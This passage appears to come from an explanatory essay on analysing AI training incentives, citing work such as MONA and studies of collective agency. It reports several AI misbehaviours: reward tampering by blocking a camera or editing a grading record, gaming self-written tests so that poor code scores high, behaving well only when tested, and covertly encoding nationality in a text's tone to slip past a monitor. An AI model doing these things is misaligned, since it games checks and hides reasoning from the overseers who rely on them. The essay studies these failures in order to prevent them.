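The environment can also keep a record of an agent's earlier actions. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then collect the reward twice. The camera stays blocked whether or not the agent remembers blocking it.

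Trimming has no effect on tampering that takes a single step. Trimming can also serve purposes unrelated to tampering. Tewolde and colleagues mention an AI system that screens blood donors and deletes what it has learned about those it rejects. They also point out that a safety test may require an agent to forget earlier tests, so that it can't behave well only when tested, as the software in some Volkswagen diesel cars did during emissions checks.

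### Choosing a node

Token nodes have the advantage of matching the model's random draws, and a few of those draws can determine the rest of a response. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) found that responses to the same mathematics problem diverged most often at words such as "let", "find" and "suppose", where the model picks an approach. But many tokens matter very little. *Towards Efficient Online Tuning of VLM Agents via Counterfactual Soft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents whose text a program converts into an action, and describes some tokens as pivotal to the action and others as having little or no effect on it.

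Turn nodes avoid this problem because a turn includes everything the model writes before the environment responds. They also suit oversight. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as long as overseers can accurately evaluate, but too short for the agent to do something unacceptably dangerous within it.

Developers can also make the turn the unit of training. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, trains each step only on its own reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. They prove that a step then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas under ordinary reinforcement learning it does. The proof of absence is the stronger half of this result, because a diagram can't establish that an incentive is present.

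In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then, with those tests in view, wrote code to solve it. The code's score depended mainly on how many of the tests it passed. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote simple tests that were easy to pass, and its code scored high but was poor. Under MONA, its code scored lower but was better. A hack that fits into one turn remains possible, because at the second step the model could write code that returns the expected answer to each test.

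Episode nodes match the scope of the reward, which often covers the whole run. They can also reveal an incentive that none of the parts has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) analyses a system with two components, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict the reward, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. By the usual single-agent test, neither component has an incentive to influence the state of the world, but together they choose the actions that raise the real reward. The paper proves that one reward-maximising agent is a valid simplified model of the pair.

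The simplification isn't always valid. In another of their examples, two decision-makers have the same payoffs as in the XML and JSON example. If each responds as well as possible to the other, they can settle on either match. A single decision-maker choosing both actions would always pick the better match, so combining the two into one node would rule out the worse one.

Jørgensen and colleagues propose treating a group as one agent to the extent that doing so predicts how the group will respond to changes. They simulated five countries whose citizens vote on pollution levels. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, modelling each country as one agent reduced prediction error by 95% under one voting system and 89% under another. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the same approach did 9% worse than that assumption.

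In the grading example, let R again be the payoff for A followed by B, with identical inputs at both steps, and suppose training starts with a total tampering probability s of 0.1. An episode node predicts tampering whenever R is above 1, and a policy node predicts it whenever R is above 4. But gradient ascent moves towards tampering only if s is above 2/R, which here requires R to be above 20. Token nodes evaluated at the policy of always working predict no tampering at any R. For R between 4 and 20, the policy node correctly identifies the better policy but wrongly predicts the outcome of training.

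The policy node still corresponds most closely to what training changes, because the same weights produce every action. But it doesn't show where in a run the tampering occurs, and its usual form leaves out how the probabilities depend on one another through the shared weights.

### Weights that training has selected

One objection to all four choices is that training adjusts the weights because some responses scored well, and the weights don't choose anything. A model might alter its grading record simply because high rewards followed that action in training.

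Kenton and colleagues support part of this objection. They define an agent as a system that would have followed a different policy if its actions had had different effects. A thermostat alone doesn't qualify, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together qualify. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the learned policy, because it can no longer adapt.

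On this view, V(s) describes which weights training favours, not a goal or calculation of the finished model. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly argues that, however an analyst describes an incentive, it affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem.

In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model scored higher for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and went on encoding it in the tone of the text. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, which limited what the training could discover and reinforce. They also warn that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. If something else has given a model a character that favours multi-step hacks, the model may still carry them out.

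The objection is weaker for language models than for simpler learned policies, because a language model with fixed weights can respond to a description of what its actions will do. Suppose the prompt says that the grading record no longer affects the score, and the model stops opening the record. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, this would be evidence that the finished model is an agent with respect to the record, at least on prompts like this one. A model that kept opening the record would more likely be repeating what training had rewarded. A researcher could run this test without retraining the model, and could vary whether the prompt describes the consequences of one step or of both together.
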